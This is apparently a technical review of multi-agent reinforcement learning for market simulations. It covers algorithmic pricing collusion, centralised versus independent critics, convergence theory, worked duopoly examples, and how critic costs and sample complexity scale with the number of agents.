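The two pairs at 0.96 look identical in their profits but respond differently to a price cut. In one, both sellers learned to expect retaliation for undercutting, but neither retaliates, so a price cut would go unpunished. In the other, both sellers match a cut in full.

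This enforcement was weak and appeared in only four of nine training runs against the undercutting rival. Price cuts of up to 5% were still profitable because the pair had settled above the monopoly price, while cuts of 20% lost money. None of the language models discovered a price war by itself, although a price war would have been more profitable than matching the cuts. Tabular Q-learners discovered it in 49 of 50 runs, but they had 30 times as much experience.

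High profits can also come from a learning error. In a simulated asset market, tabular Q-learners moved 86% of the way from competitive to cartel trading, yet when one of them traded more, the others did not respond and the deviation was profitable. The learners traded cautiously because random noise had made aggressive orders look bad early in training, so they stopped trying such orders.

Among the nine language models that set prices from a prompt alone, only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts. It reached prices close to a cartel's in two of eight sessions, and its average profit was not clearly above the Nash level.

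According to Schlechtinger and colleagues, German and European competition law generally treats high prices as neutral unless the firms coordinate in some way. Sellers that learn to charge high prices from their own profits need not exchange anything, but training on summed profits requires someone to collect every firm's figures and combine them into one reward, which would leave much clearer evidence of coordination.

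## Does a centralised critic help competitors who keep their own rewards?

A centralised critic helps competitors estimate their own profits, because it removes an error that arises when their rivals are learning too. In one simulated electricity market, it also brought the agents much closer to a Nash equilibrium. It does not guarantee that they reach one, and in some games agents with perfectly accurate critics move further from the equilibrium at every step. Several market studies compare algorithms by profit alone, which doesn't show whether the agents are closer to equilibrium, because moving towards it can raise or lower profits.

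### A test in a simulated electricity market

*Non-stationarity in multiagent reinforcement learning in electricity market simulation* (Renshaw-Whitman, Zobernig and colleagues, 2024) simulates power companies that bid to supply electricity for the next day. In each single-round episode, the companies bid, the market clears and each company receives its own profit. The study compares DDPG, whose critics are given only their own company's bid, with MADDPG, whose critics are given every company's bid.

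They measured the critic's error, which is the gap between predicted and actual profit, and the optimality deficit, which is how much more an agent could earn by switching to its best reply. The error can be zero even when the deficit is large. Suppose two companies both charge 100 in a market where the cheaper seller serves every customer. Each unit costs 40, and customers buy (500 − price)/2 units, or 200 in total. If the companies split the sales, each earns 100 × 60 = 6,000, and a critic that predicts this has zero error. But a company that charged slightly less than 100 would sell all 200 units and earn almost 12,000, so its optimality deficit is about 6,000.

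In the simplest experiments, each company chose from 30 bids (three quantities at ten prices) and kept a table of values for its own bids. A company without rivals learned to bid well. When three companies learned at once, the critic error still fell to nearly zero but the optimality deficit stayed positive, so the companies predicted their profits accurately but bid badly. When the companies also couldn't see one another's costs and capacities, neither measure reached zero.

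The main comparison used neural networks and let companies set any price. The cheapest company served the whole market. A monopolist should charge 270 here, while two competitors should charge about 40, which leaves them almost no profit. Each case had three runs of 100,000 rounds.

| Sellers | Critic error | Optimality deficit |
|---|---|---|
| One DDPG seller without rivals | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| One DDPG seller against a rival that always charges its cost | Near 0 | Near 0 |
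| Two DDPG sellers | High | High |
| Two MADDPG sellers | Much lower than with DDPG | Much lower than with DDPG |

The second case shows that DDPG could cope with a rival as long as the rival did not learn. The last two cases are good evidence that a centralised critic helps competitors, because the reward and the rest of the algorithm were the same in both. But they covered only two sellers in a one-round market.

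A likely reason for the gap is the replay buffer, which held a quarter of each run. Suppose the buffer for the previous section's duopoly contains early rounds where both firms made 3 units and earned 18, and later rounds where both made the equilibrium output of 4 and earned 16. An independent critic learns that making 3 units pays better than making 4, so its actor cuts output. But the rival now makes 4 units, so 3 units earn only 3 × 5 = 15. A centralised critic links the profit of 18 to the pair of outputs (3, 3). Once firm 1 has tried 3 units against the rival's 4, the critic can learn that the pair (3, 4) is worth 15.

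### What the convergence theorems prove

Renshaw-Whitman and colleagues say they have proved conditions under which centralised training is guaranteed to reach a Nash equilibrium. Their theorems prove only that the critics learn the rewards. They consider two agents with finite lists of actions, so agent i's critic is a table with one entry for each pair of actions. The table converges to the true rewards if:

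1. each update changes only the entry for the pair of actions just played;
2. the update shrinks that entry's error by at least a fixed factor ρ below 1;
3. every pair whose entry is still wrong keeps occurring with some probability.

For example, if the true reward is 16, the entry starts at 0 and ρ is 0.9, the error is 5.6 after ten visits and 0.08 after fifty. The third condition needs to be slightly stronger than the theorem states. If a pair occurred in round t with probability 1/(t + 1)², its probability would never be zero, but the expected number of visits over an infinite run would be only about 0.64.

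The theorems do not cover how the agents choose actions once they know the table. Suppose two players of Rock-Paper-Scissors have critics with no error, and each plays the best reply to the other's last move. If they start with Rock against Paper, they go through six different pairs of moves, return to Rock against Paper, and repeat this cycle for ever.

A corollary extends the result to games with several steps if the critic covers whole sequences of actions. Covering whole sequences keeps the true values fixed, but it makes the critic's table enormous. With two companies that each choose among 30 bids in every hour of a day, the table would need about 10⁷¹ entries.

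### An exact critic can still lead away from equilibrium

MADDPG's actors do not jump to the best reply. They take small steps along the slope of their critics. To see what these steps do on their own, suppose that the critics are exact, each actor is a single number and both actors move at once with step size η. In the duopoly, the updates are

q₁ ← q₁ + η(12 − 2q₁ − q₂) and q₂ ← q₂ + η(12 − 2q₂ − q₁).

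Let e₁ = q₁ − 4 and e₂ = q₂ − 4. Each step multiplies e₁ + e₂ by 1 − 3η and e₁ − e₂ by 1 − η. Both shrink to zero if η is below 2/3, so the firms converge to (4, 4) from any starting point.

Now take a game where agent 1 chooses a number x, agent 2 chooses y, and their rewards are r₁ = xy and r₂ = −xy. The only equilibrium is (0, 0). The slope of r₁ with respect to x is y, and the slope of r₂ with respect to y is −x, so the updates are

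x ← x + ηy and y ← y − ηx.

The new squared distance from (0, 0) is (x + ηy)² + (y − ηx)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²). Every step therefore multiplies the distance by √(1 + η²), which is more than 1 for any step size, so the agents slowly spiral outwards around the equilibrium.

| Steps with η = 0.1 | Duopoly, starting at (6, 0) | Distance from equilibrium in the xy game, starting at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | (5.02, 2.93) | 1.05 |
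| 50 | (4.02, 3.98) | 1.28 |
| 100 | (4.00, 4.00) | 1.64 |
| 1,000 | (4.00, 4.00) | 144.8 |

An exact independent critic would give the same steps, because the slope of r₁ is y whether or not the critic takes y as an input. So the spiral comes from the game and the updates, and better critics can't remove it. MADDPG's original formula may make it worse, because it takes the rival's action from the replay buffer. If each agent responds to the other's action from one step earlier, the distance grows about three times as fast.

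*Stackelberg Games for Learning Emergent Behaviors During Competitive Autocurricula* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) writes out MADDPG in this form for two players with opposite rewards. One critic is enough, because player 2's value is minus player 1's. One actor follows the critic's gradient upwards and the other follows it downwards. The paper then changes the update so that one player, the leader, takes into account how the other will respond, which can lead to a different outcome from the Nash equilibrium. In the duopoly, a leader would make 6 units and its rival 3, instead of 4 each.

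Sidahmed and Chavdarova (2024), in *Addressing Rotational Learning Dynamics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained MADDPG on Rock-Paper-Scissors and on matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Over 60,000 episodes, the policies eventually moved away from the equilibrium of playing each action equally often. Policies trained with MATD3, which gives each agent two critics and uses the lower estimate, did the same.

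They then kept the critics and changed only the parameter updates. Their best method, lookahead, saves a copy of all the networks, takes k ordinary steps and then moves part of the way back to the copy. In the xy game with η = 0.1, ten steps carry the agents about 57 degrees around the equilibrium. Moving halfway back in a straight line then leaves them at 90% of their original distance from it. Lookahead came close to the equilibrium in both games.

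A second method, extragradient, takes a trial step, computes the slopes there, and then uses those slopes to take the real step from the original point. In the xy game, each step multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by √(1 − η² + η⁴), so with η = 0.1 a distance of 1 shrinks to 0.007 after 1,000 steps. But in the Rock-Paper-Scissors experiment, extragradient did only slightly better than ordinary steps.

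The rewards in these runs were misleading. The ordinary MADDPG agents in Rock-Paper-Scissors kept repeating a few actions and drawing with each other, so their rewards levelled off and training looked finished, but an opponent that noticed the pattern could have beaten them. The lookahead agents played close to the equilibrium, although their rewards never levelled off.

### When learning does settle

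Kohring (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for the Computation of Market Equilibria*, lists the main cases in which gradient learning provably settles. One is the potential game, where every agent's slope is also the slope of one common function. The duopoly is such a game, with the function

Φ = 12(q₁ + q₂) − q₁² − q₂² − q₁q₂.

The slope of Φ with respect to q₁ is 12 − 2q₁ − q₂, the same as the slope of firm 1's profit. The same holds for firm 2 and q₂, so each firm increases Φ when it follows its own profit gradient. Φ is largest at (4, 4). It is not the firms' summed profit, so firms can share a potential function without sharing a reward. The xy game has no potential function.

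Learning also converges in games that satisfy a condition called strict monotonicity, and near certain well-behaved equilibria if the agents start close enough. But starting near an equilibrium is not always enough. Mazumdar (2019), in *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games*, studied games where the state responds linearly to the agents' actions and costs are quadratic. In many of them, the agents ended up in cycles whose average was not an equilibrium either. Zhang, Yang and Başar (2019), in *Policy Optimization Provably Converges to Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Games*, proved that when two players in such a game have exactly opposite rewards, nested updates, with one player's optimisation inside the other's, do reach the equilibrium.

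Auctions fall between these cases because learning usually works in them, but the standard theory does not explain why. In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. With two bidders whose values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, each bids half its value in equilibrium. Kohring trained a neural network for each bidder on that bidder's own profit, without a centralised critic, and the networks came close to equilibrium in many kinds of auction. So convergence does not require a centralised critic, although Renshaw-Whitman and colleagues say their theorem shows that it does.

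*On the Convergence of Learning Algorithms in Bayesian Auction Games* (Bichler, 2023) showed that first- and second-price auctions are not monotone, so the usual convergence proofs don't apply. It also showed that if learners settle on a bidding rule that rises steadily with the bidder's value, that rule must be the equilibrium, but it did not show that they will settle. *Computing Bayes Nash Equilibrium Strategies in Auction Games* (2022) offers a partial explanation of why they might. Its numerical analysis suggests that in several well-known auctions, a bidder's expected profit rises to a single peak over large ranges of bids, so a bidder who follows the slope will probably reach that peak.

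General theory guarantees only that the average behaviour of many learners approaches a broad set of outcomes, some far from equilibrium. In *Simultaneous Gradient Learning in First-Price Auctions*, Bürgermeister, Bichler and colleagues (2026) define a smaller set that accounts for which changes a gradient step can make. In many first-price auctions, this set shrinks towards the equilibrium as the grid of allowed bids becomes finer. They say that a full theory of convergence is still missing.

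### Market studies that compare profits

Renshaw-Whitman and colleagues also ran a market in which two companies each chose a price and a quantity, and neither could serve every customer. The MADDPG companies earned less than the DDPG companies. The researchers could not easily compute the best reply in this market, so they reported profits instead of the optimality deficit. They concluded that a market designer who relied on the DDPG results would overestimate how much companies can exploit the market. The profit comparison doesn't test this directly, but it is plausible because the DDPG critics also had larger errors, and an independent critic with old data can wrongly favour low output, as in the duopoly example.

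In *Approximating Nash Equilibrium in Day-ahead Electricity Market Bidding*, Du, Li and colleagues (2021) found that MADDPG earned rewards 18.2% higher than DDPG and 38.5% higher than a deep Q-network. Three of the nine generators on a 30-bus test grid could bid up to 1.5 times their cost, and each learned from its own profit. When the power lines had no limits, all three bid their true cost. With limits of 10 MW on two lines, generator 2 learned to bid high at peak hours, while the other two bid their true cost and benefited from the higher price. The three generators' profits were on average 41% higher than with truthful bidding.

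Du and colleagues checked the bids against a conventional optimisation method that adjusts one generator's bids at a time until none changes. On one test day, each generator's profit differed by 3% to 9% between the two methods. They also argue that no generator would gain by changing its bids, and they simulated one such change, in which generator 3 also bid high. This is better evidence than profit alone, but most other changes remain untested.

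Centralised critics also earned higher average profits in the retail benchmark in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Pricing* (Amma, 2026), but ten runs were too few to establish a difference. Three sellers set monthly prices for two simulated years, with demand fitted to real shop data. Average profit was 0.91 with MAPPO, 0.79 with MADDPG and 0.62 with independent DDPG, with standard deviations of 0.72, 0.69 and 1.12. The gap of 0.12 between MAPPO and MADDPG has a standard error of about 0.3, and the gap of 0.29 between MAPPO and independent DDPG has a standard error of about 0.4.

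The reward is also a problem, because Amma's overall objective is the average profit of all three sellers and MAPPO uses one value function for all of them. If that function predicts the average, MAPPO's sellers partly learn to act as a cartel, and their higher profit would come from the reward rather than the critic's inputs. None of the tests checks whether a seller could gain by changing its price.

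The closest comparison of two otherwise similar methods is in a supplement to *EU-ETS under attack* (Gonzalez-Ruiz, Rodriguez-Pardo and colleagues, August 2026), a study of Italy's power sector. Sixteen generating companies and a policymaker make investment decisions from 2025 to 2040. The main simulations use independent PPO. The supplement repeats one market design with MAPPO, using three runs for each method with and without the policy under study. That policy removes the carbon price from some gas plants' bids.

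The MAPPO critic has a separate output for each agent, so every company keeps its own reward. Training curves, total costs and emissions were similar for MAPPO and independent PPO. Companies trained with independent PPO built more solar power, while those trained with MAPPO built more offshore wind. With both methods, the policy led to slightly lower costs and much higher emissions. This agreement makes the policy result more credible, but it doesn't show that either method reached an equilibrium, since both could have stopped at similar points away from one.

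| Study | Centralised critic compared with independent learning | Check for equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Renshaw-Whitman and colleagues, price only | Much lower optimality deficit | Best reply computed |
| Renshaw-Whitman and colleagues, price and quantity | Lower profit | None |
| Du and colleagues | Rewards 18.2% higher | Another method on one day, plus one changed bid |
| Amma | Higher profit, within the noise | None |
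| Gonzalez-Ruiz and colleagues | Similar outcomes | None |

### Why profit can't show which method is right

In the duopoly, profits fall when the firms move from the cartel outcome to the equilibrium, and rise when they move there from overproduction:

| Output of each firm | Profit of each firm | Optimality deficit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 16 | 0 |
| 5 | 10 | 2.25 |

If independent learners stop at 3 units each, a better method lowers profits, as in the Delft price-and-quantity market. If they stop at 5, a better method raises profits, as the retail benchmark might suggest. Neither result therefore shows whether centralised critics work well or badly. The two studies might not conflict, because their markets differ.

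The optimality deficit is a direct measure, but computing it requires finding the best reply. Kohring estimates it for auctions by sampling a bidder's possible values and trying a grid of alternative bids for each, against many samples of the rivals' bids. *A Dual-Positive Monotone Parameterization for Multi-Segment Bids and a Validity Assessment Framework* (2026) applies the idea to a 39-bus electricity market that is too complex for a grid search. It holds the other companies' policies fixed and trains a new learner to find a more profitable reply. The estimate can be too low, because the new learner may miss the best reply. For example, when each firm in the duopoly produces 3 units, a learner that finds only the reply of 4 units would give an estimated gain of 2 instead of 2.25.

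### Who could train such a critic?

A simulator can supply everything a centralised critic needs, so a regulator or researcher who models a whole market can train one. Renshaw-Whitman and colleagues do this by adding the market designer as another MADDPG agent, which sets a price cap while the companies learn to bid. Without a cap, the equilibrium price in their market would be 270 with one company, 155 with three and about 117 with five. Prices ended up high when the designer's reward favoured producers, and fell towards the production cost of 40 as the reward shifted towards consumers. Results varied considerably between settings.

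Real competitors rarely have the data a centralised critic needs. *Harnessing Implicit Cooperation* (2026), a study of local energy markets, points out that participants would have to reveal private information such as their battery levels, consumption and costs. Gonzalez-Ruiz and colleagues chose independent PPO partly because competing power companies should not share such information. Du and colleagues suggest that historical data could be enough for training. Past records can show what rivals bid, but MADDPG also needs the bids that rivals' current policies would make next.

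One company could train the critic in its own simulator, with guesses about its rivals, but wrong guesses lead to wrong policies. Suppose firm 1 in the duopoly assumes that firm 2 also produces for free, when firm 2's units cost 3 each. Firm 1 would learn to make 4 units, but in the true equilibrium firm 1 makes 5 and firm 2 makes 2.

*Fully-Decentralized MADDPG with Networked Agents* tries to avoid the need for data by having each agent guess the others' behaviour from its own observations. Each agent still needs to see its rivals' actions, which is possible for posted prices but not for sealed bids. For competitive games, the method also assumes that rivals want to reduce the agent's own reward, which is true in a game with opposite rewards but not in a market. If firm 1 makes 4 units, a rival that only wanted to hurt it would make 8 and drive the price to zero, while a rival that wanted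 profit would make 4.

### AlphaStar's critic

The best-known system to train competitors with a centralised critic is AlphaStar, which DeepMind built in 2019 for the video game StarCraft II. Players see only the parts of the map near their own units, so they have to guess what the opponent is doing. During training, AlphaStar's critic also received the opponent's observations, which made it easier to judge who was winning. The actor saw only its own side, as a human player would. DeepMind ran both sides of every training match, so the opponent's observations were always available. *TStarBot-X* (2020), a later StarCraft II project, also gave its critic the full game state during training.

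DeepMind used a league of agents, rather than the critic, to deal with cycles in StarCraft. Strategies in the game can beat one another in a circle, as in Rock-Paper-Scissors, so an agent that trains only against its latest opponent can forget how to beat older ones. *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021) describes how the league's main agents played against a growing pool of opponents. Some of these opponents, called main exploiters, trained to find weaknesses in the main agents, while league exploiters looked for weaknesses in the whole pool.

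According to *AI and Wargaming* (2020), AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked human players. Its success depended on human game records and a large amount of computing, with the league running for 14 days on 16 specialised processors per agent. Gonzalez-Ruiz and colleagues ruled out a league for their power-market study because of its cost.

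## How does the cost of a joint value function grow with the number of agents?

The growth depends on whether we measure size, computation or data. A table of joint values grows exponentially with the number of agents. A neural network avoids this because its input can grow in proportion to the number of agents, but training one network per agent makes the computation grow at least with the square of that number. The experience required can still grow exponentially, because a network that accepts any joint action as input may have been trained on only some of them.

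### The size of a table and of a network

With n agents and |A| actions each, a table of joint values needs |A|ⁿ entries for every state. In the simplest experiments by Renshaw-Whitman and colleagues, each power company chose among 30 bids. Three companies have 27,000 possible joint bids, five have 24.3 million and ten have about 5.9 × 10¹⁴. At four bytes per entry, one company's table would take 108 kilobytes with three companies, 97 megabytes with five and 2.4 petabytes with ten. An independent learner's table has 30 entries however many rivals it has.

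Choosing actions one agent at a time doesn't remove the growth. Six agents with five actions each have 15,625 joint actions. *An Efficient Approach for Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning Problems* (Aso-Mollar and Onaindia, 2025) replaces the single joint choice with a supervisor that assigns an action to agent 1, then to agent 2, and so on. The supervisor has only five options at a time, but it must track the actions already assigned, so each state of the game becomes 3,906 states in which it has to choose. With five options in each, a table would need 19,530 values per game state, more than the original 15,625. The method relies on neural networks handling many states better than many actions. It also maximises the sum of the agents' rewards, so it suits a team but not competing firms.

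A neural critic takes the joint action as an input instead of storing a separate value for every joint action. If each of ten companies bids a price and a quantity, the critic receives 20 action inputs. Lowe and colleagues list this linear growth as a downside of MADDPG, but it is much slower than the |A|ⁿ growth of a table.

The critic's input grows linearly with the number of agents only if each agent's observation keeps the same length. In predator-prey, each predator observes the other predators' positions and velocities. Suppose an observation contains four numbers about each agent in the game. With three agents, each observation has 12 numbers and the critic receives 36. With 30 agents, each observation has 120 numbers and the critic receives 3,600, which is 100 times as many inputs for ten times as many agents. Most of these numbers are duplicates, so a designer could instead give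 the critic each agent's four numbers once, or 120 inputs for 30 agents.

### Why one critic per agent costs n²

Suppose each agent contributes o numbers of observation and a numbers of action, and the first layer of the critic has h hidden units. The critic multiplies every input by a separate weight for every hidden unit, so

first-layer weights of one critic = n(o + a)h,

first-layer weights of n critics = n²(o + a)h.

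The total cost of the critics' first layers grows as n², with one factor of n from the width of the input and the other from the number of critics. The later layers have a fixed width, so their total cost grows only in proportion to n. Jensen and Goppelsroeder (2026), in *Scalable Neighborhood-Based Multi-Agent Actor-Critic*, also derive n² for the cost of an update.

The table assumes 25 inputs per agent and two hidden layers of 64 units, the layer sizes in the original MADDPG experiments. It leaves out bias terms.

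| Agents | First layer of one team critic | First layers, one critic per agent | All layers, one critic per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4,800 | 14,400 | 26,880 |
| 10 | 16,000 | 160,000 | 201,600 |
| 30 | 48,000 | 1,440,000 | 1,564,800 |
| 100 | 160,000 | 16,000,000 | 16,416,000 |

From 3 to 30 agents, the number of weights in the critics' first layers grows by a factor of 100, but the total grows by a factor of 58 because the later layers, which grow more slowly, hold almost half of the weights at three agents.

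When hidden layers are wide and each agent adds few inputs, the quadratic term stays small until there are many agents. Renshaw-Whitman and colleagues write that their computation per update is linear in the number of agents, which is almost true for their networks. In their price-only market, each company adds one input, and the critics have two layers of 300 units. With five companies, the critics' first layers would hold 7,500 of about 459,000 weights, so the cost would grow almost in proportion to the number of critics.

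Agents that share one reward can avoid the extra factor of n by training a single critic. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Problems with Combined Individual and Team Reward* (Sheikh and Bölöni, 2020) reports that the number of parameters is proportional to n²(o + a) for MADDPG's critics and to n(o + a) for one shared critic.

Separate rewards do not always require separate networks either. A MAPPO critic with one output per agent can estimate 30 different returns in one pass, using 30 × 64 = 1,920 output weights instead of 64. MADDPG gains less from this design because each actor needs the gradient of its own agent's value with respect to its own action, which takes a separate pass through the network for each agent.

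Sharing a critic can also hurt performance. Jensen and Goppelsroeder tried one shared critic for groups of cooperating agents in predator-prey. The agents' total reward settled at about 5, compared with about 10 for independent DDPG in the original MADDPG code. The experiment was preliminary and used an unusual update scheme, so it is only weak evidence about team critics in general.

### Measured training times

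In *Scalability Bottlenecks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Gogineni, Wei and colleagues (2023) trained MADDPG and two closely related algorithms, MATD3 and MASAC, on predator-prey with 3 to 48 agents, using one graphics card and 60,000 episodes per run. Updating the networks took about 35% of the training time with 3 agents and about 90% with 48.

These shares give a rough estimate of how update time grows with the number of agents. Gogineni and colleagues found that the time for choosing actions grows linearly and that the remaining steps take negligible time. Suppose training with 3 agents takes 100 minutes, 35 of them for updates. With 48 agents, 16 times as many, the other 65 minutes become 1,040. If that is 10% of the total, the updates take 9,360 minutes, about 267 times as long, which is close to the factor of 16² = 256 that quadratic growth would give.

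However, an average of 61% of the update time went into collecting stored experience, not into the matrix multiplications in the derivation above. Computing the critics' targets took 21% and adjusting the networks took 18%. Each agent draws its own batch of 1,024 past steps and reads every agent's record of each step, so n agents make n² × 1,024 reads per update. That is 9,216 reads with 3 agents and about 2.4 million with 48. The reads are scattered across memory, so the processor often has to wait for data.

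Better programming can reduce this part of the computation. If all agents learned from the same batch, the program would need only n × 1,024 reads. The same researchers tried a smaller change in *Towards Efficient Multi-Agent Learning Systems* (2023), reading runs of neighbouring steps instead of scattered ones. With 12 agents, this cut the time spent collecting experience by 27% and total training time by 10.2%, without a significant loss of reward.

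The usual code also updates the agents one after another. *Characterizing Speed Performance of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that MADDPG trains all its agents on a single thread, so running more copies of the simulator does not speed up the updates. Updating the agents in parallel would take less time but not reduce the total computation.

The width of the critics' input affects speed more in larger populations. In an informal test on one machine, Jensen and Goppelsroeder timed MADDPG against a version whose critics receive input from only a few nearby agents, with otherwise identical networks. The smaller critics were faster, and the gap widened beyond 45 agents.

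### Enough inputs, too little experience

Renshaw-Whitman and colleagues trained their companies for 100,000 rounds. If the companies tried all 30 bids equally often, three companies would play each joint bid about 3.7 times. Five companies would play at most 0.4% of their joint bids, and ten would play fewer than one in five billion. A critic for ten companies would be small enough to train on a laptop, but nearly all of its values would be guesses about joint bids the companies had never played.

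How well a network estimates the values of untried joint actions depends on the game. In the earlier output market, a firm's profit depends only on its own output and the total, however many firms there are, so a network could learn to predict profit from a small fraction of the joint actions. In the game where ten agents earn a reward only if all of them choose 1, the other 1,023 joint actions provide no evidence of the reward.

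MADDPG also doesn't need an accurate value for every joint action. Its actors use the critic's slopes near the actions the agents already take, so the most important values are those for which the agents have the most data. However, this means the actors may never find a much better joint action far from their current behaviour.

### The curse of multiagents

Sample complexity is the number of episodes or samples a method needs to get within a chosen error ε of its goal. *V-Learning* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) calls the exponential growth of the joint action space with the number of agents the "curse of multiagents". If the value of every joint action can be anything, learning them all requires trying each joint action at least once. Earlier methods that worked with joint values therefore had sample complexities proportional to the product of the agents' action counts.

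V-learning avoids the product by not learning joint values at all. Each agent keeps one value V for each state at each time step, along with a policy, and does the following:

1. The agent draws an action from its policy and observes its own reward r and the next state s′.
2. It moves V(s) towards r + V(s′), plus a bonus that is larger for states it has rarely visited.
3. It passes the action and its result to an adversarial bandit algorithm, which updates the policy for that state. This is a rule for choosing repeatedly among options whose payoffs may change in any way between rounds.

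The third step is the main difference from independent Q-learning, which non-stationarity undermines. A bandit algorithm of this kind guarantees that, over time, the agent does almost as well as the best fixed choice would have done, whatever the other agents did. V-learning agents do not need to see one another's actions.

In the table, H is the number of steps in an episode, S is the number of states, Aᵢ is the number of actions agent i has, and A is the largest Aᵢ. The formulas leave out constants and logarithms.

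| Method | Goal | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier method over joint actions | Correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium | H⁴S² × (A₁ × … × Aₙ) / ε² |
| V-learning | Coarse correlated equilibrium | H⁵SA / ε² |
| V-learning | Correlated equilibrium | H⁵SA² / ε² |
| V-learning | Nash equilibrium, two players with opposite rewards | H⁵SA / ε² |

In the V-learning results, the number of episodes needed grows only logarithmically with the number of agents. In a market with one state, one step, 30 bids per company, profits scaled between 0 and 1, and ε = 0.1, the formula for joint actions gives 2.4 billion episodes for five companies. V-learning's formulas give 3,000 for a coarse correlated equilibrium and 90,000 for a correlated one. With ten companies, the formula for joint actions gives about 6 × 10¹⁶ episodes, while V-learning's formulas still give 3,000 and 90,000. Because the formulas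 omit constants, they show how the number of episodes needed grows but not how many a real run would take.

V-learning has the better guarantee when there are many agents or many actions, but not in every game. For two players with opposite rewards, an earlier joint-action method needs about H³SA₁A₂/ε² episodes. With 24 steps per episode and 30 actions per player, V-learning's formula gives about 19 times as many, because it has two more factors of 24 and only one fewer factor of 30.

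### Weaker equilibria and other conditions

Outside two-player zero-sum games, V-learning is designed to find correlated and coarse correlated equilibria, which are weaker than Nash equilibria. In a correlated equilibrium, a shared random signal gives each player a recommended action, and no player gains by deviating after seeing its recommendation. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, no player gains by deciding in advance to ignore the signal and follow its own plan.

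Rock-Paper-Scissors shows the difference between a coarse correlated equilibrium and a correlated equilibrium. Suppose both players are told to play the same action, chosen uniformly at random. They always draw, so each gets 0. A player who ignores the signal faces an opponent who plays each action equally often, and so still averages 0. This makes the arrangement a coarse correlated equilibrium. It is not a correlated equilibrium, because a player told to play Rock knows that the opponent will play Rock too, and can win with Paper.

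Jin and colleagues do not try to find Nash equilibria in general games because finding them is PPAD-complete even in games with a single round. Nobody knows an efficient algorithm for PPAD-complete problems, and most theorists doubt that one exists. More data would not remove this difficulty.

The theorems also assume finitely many states and actions, episodes of fixed length and players who all see the full state. After training, the agents play a random mixture of the policies they used during training, rather than their latest ones, so they must store those policies. For the two correlated equilibria, all agents also need the same random seed before they start. That would be a strange requirement for rival firms, which would have to accept a common signal that coordinates their actions.

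Later theory relaxes some of these conditions:

- *Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent RL in Markov Games With a Generative Model* (2022) assumes a simulator that can return a sample for any state and joint action on request. Its method, Q-FTRL, needs samples in proportion to the sum of the action counts. For five companies with 30 bids each, the sum is 150 and the product is 24.3 million. The result for more than two players treats their number as a fixed constant.
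- *Breaking the Curse of Multiagents in a Large State Space* (2023) finds coarse correlated equilibria whose policies depend only on the current state, so agents do not have to replay a mixture of old policies. With finite states and actions, it needs about H⁶S²A/ε² episodes, HS times as many as V-learning.
- *Refined Sample Complexity for Markov Games with Independent Linear Function Approximation* (2024) handles very large state spaces by giving each agent its own linear value model. Its requirement grows polynomially with the number of agents and only logarithmically with the largest action count.

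According to *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Q-FTRL is as efficient as any method can be at finding Nash equilibria between two players with opposite rewards. It is not yet known whether it can be as efficient as possible in other games.

None of these theorems covers MADDPG or MAPPO with neural networks, or shows that a centralised critic can learn from little data. V-learning reaches its equilibria without a centralised critic.

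### When the number of agents changes

A standard centralised critic has a fixed number of inputs. If ten agents contribute 25 inputs each, adding an eleventh lengthens the critic's input from 250 numbers to 275, and the network has no weights for the new 25. Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson (2026), in *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus*, conclude that methods using centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE) need retraining whenever the number of agents changes.

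This is true of the critic, but an actor can keep working in a larger group if its own observation keeps the same length. Whether it still acts well depends on the game. In the duopoly, each firm makes 4 units at equilibrium. If a third firm enters and all three make 4 units, total output is 12 and the price falls to 0. The new equilibrium is 3 units each, at a price of 3 and a profit of 9 per firm. The firms would have to learn again even if they had never used a centralised critic.

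A designer can reserve inputs for agents that may join later and set those inputs to zero until then. This avoids rebuilding the network, but the critic learns nothing about the extra agents until some training episodes include them.

Amaya-Corredor and colleagues avoid retraining by studying agents that barely interact. In their simulated power grid, each building manages its own demand and battery, and the buildings interact only through a limit on their total use of the grid. Each building's policy takes in a penalty that rises when consumption is too high, and neighbouring buildings average their penalties to keep them similar. They trained one policy for buildings with normal demand and one for buildings with double demand, in a total of 26.7 minutes. The same two policies then controlled groups of 7 to 1,000 buildings.

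### Do centralised critics stop at a few dozen agents?

Amaya-Corredor and colleagues also write that the cost of centralised critics limits their practical use to "a few dozen agents". They did not measure this limit, because they ran their scaling test, with 10 to 1,000 agents, only on their own method. For earlier methods that handle constrained problems where agents affect one another's states, they list maximum populations of 5 to 20. These are the largest populations researchers have tried, and the methods may be able to handle more.

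Gogineni and colleagues trained MADDPG with 48 agents on a single graphics card in 2023, so training a few dozen agents is feasible. Memory alone would not rule out many more. With 25 inputs per agent and 64 hidden units, 1,000 separate critics have about 1.6 billion first-layer weights in total. Storing these weights, their target copies and the optimiser's records takes about 26 gigabytes. A single team critic of the same width has 1.6 million first-layer weights.

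Training time is a bigger obstacle for separate critics. If it keeps growing with the square of the number of agents, a run that takes one hour with 48 agents takes about 18 days with 1,000. A team critic avoids much of this training time, but it still has to learn how 1,000 agents' actions affect one return.

*Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) reports results for 10,000 agents that learn from recorded play in a simulated battle. The method trains on a sample of the agents. The sampling error shrinks in proportion to 1/√M, where M is the number of sampled agents, so the sample does not have to grow with the population. In tests with 25, 50, 100 and 200 sampled agents, performance levelled off by 100, with no significant gain at 200 over five runs.

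These two systems have far more than a few dozen agents, but neither trains a critic on the observations and actions of its whole population, so they do not refute the claim about full centralised critics. The evidence supports a weaker version of that claim, that separate critics become slow beyond a few dozen agents when each takes input from every agent. The exact number depends on the hardware, the code and the size of the observations.

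## What do large discrete action sets add to the difficulty?

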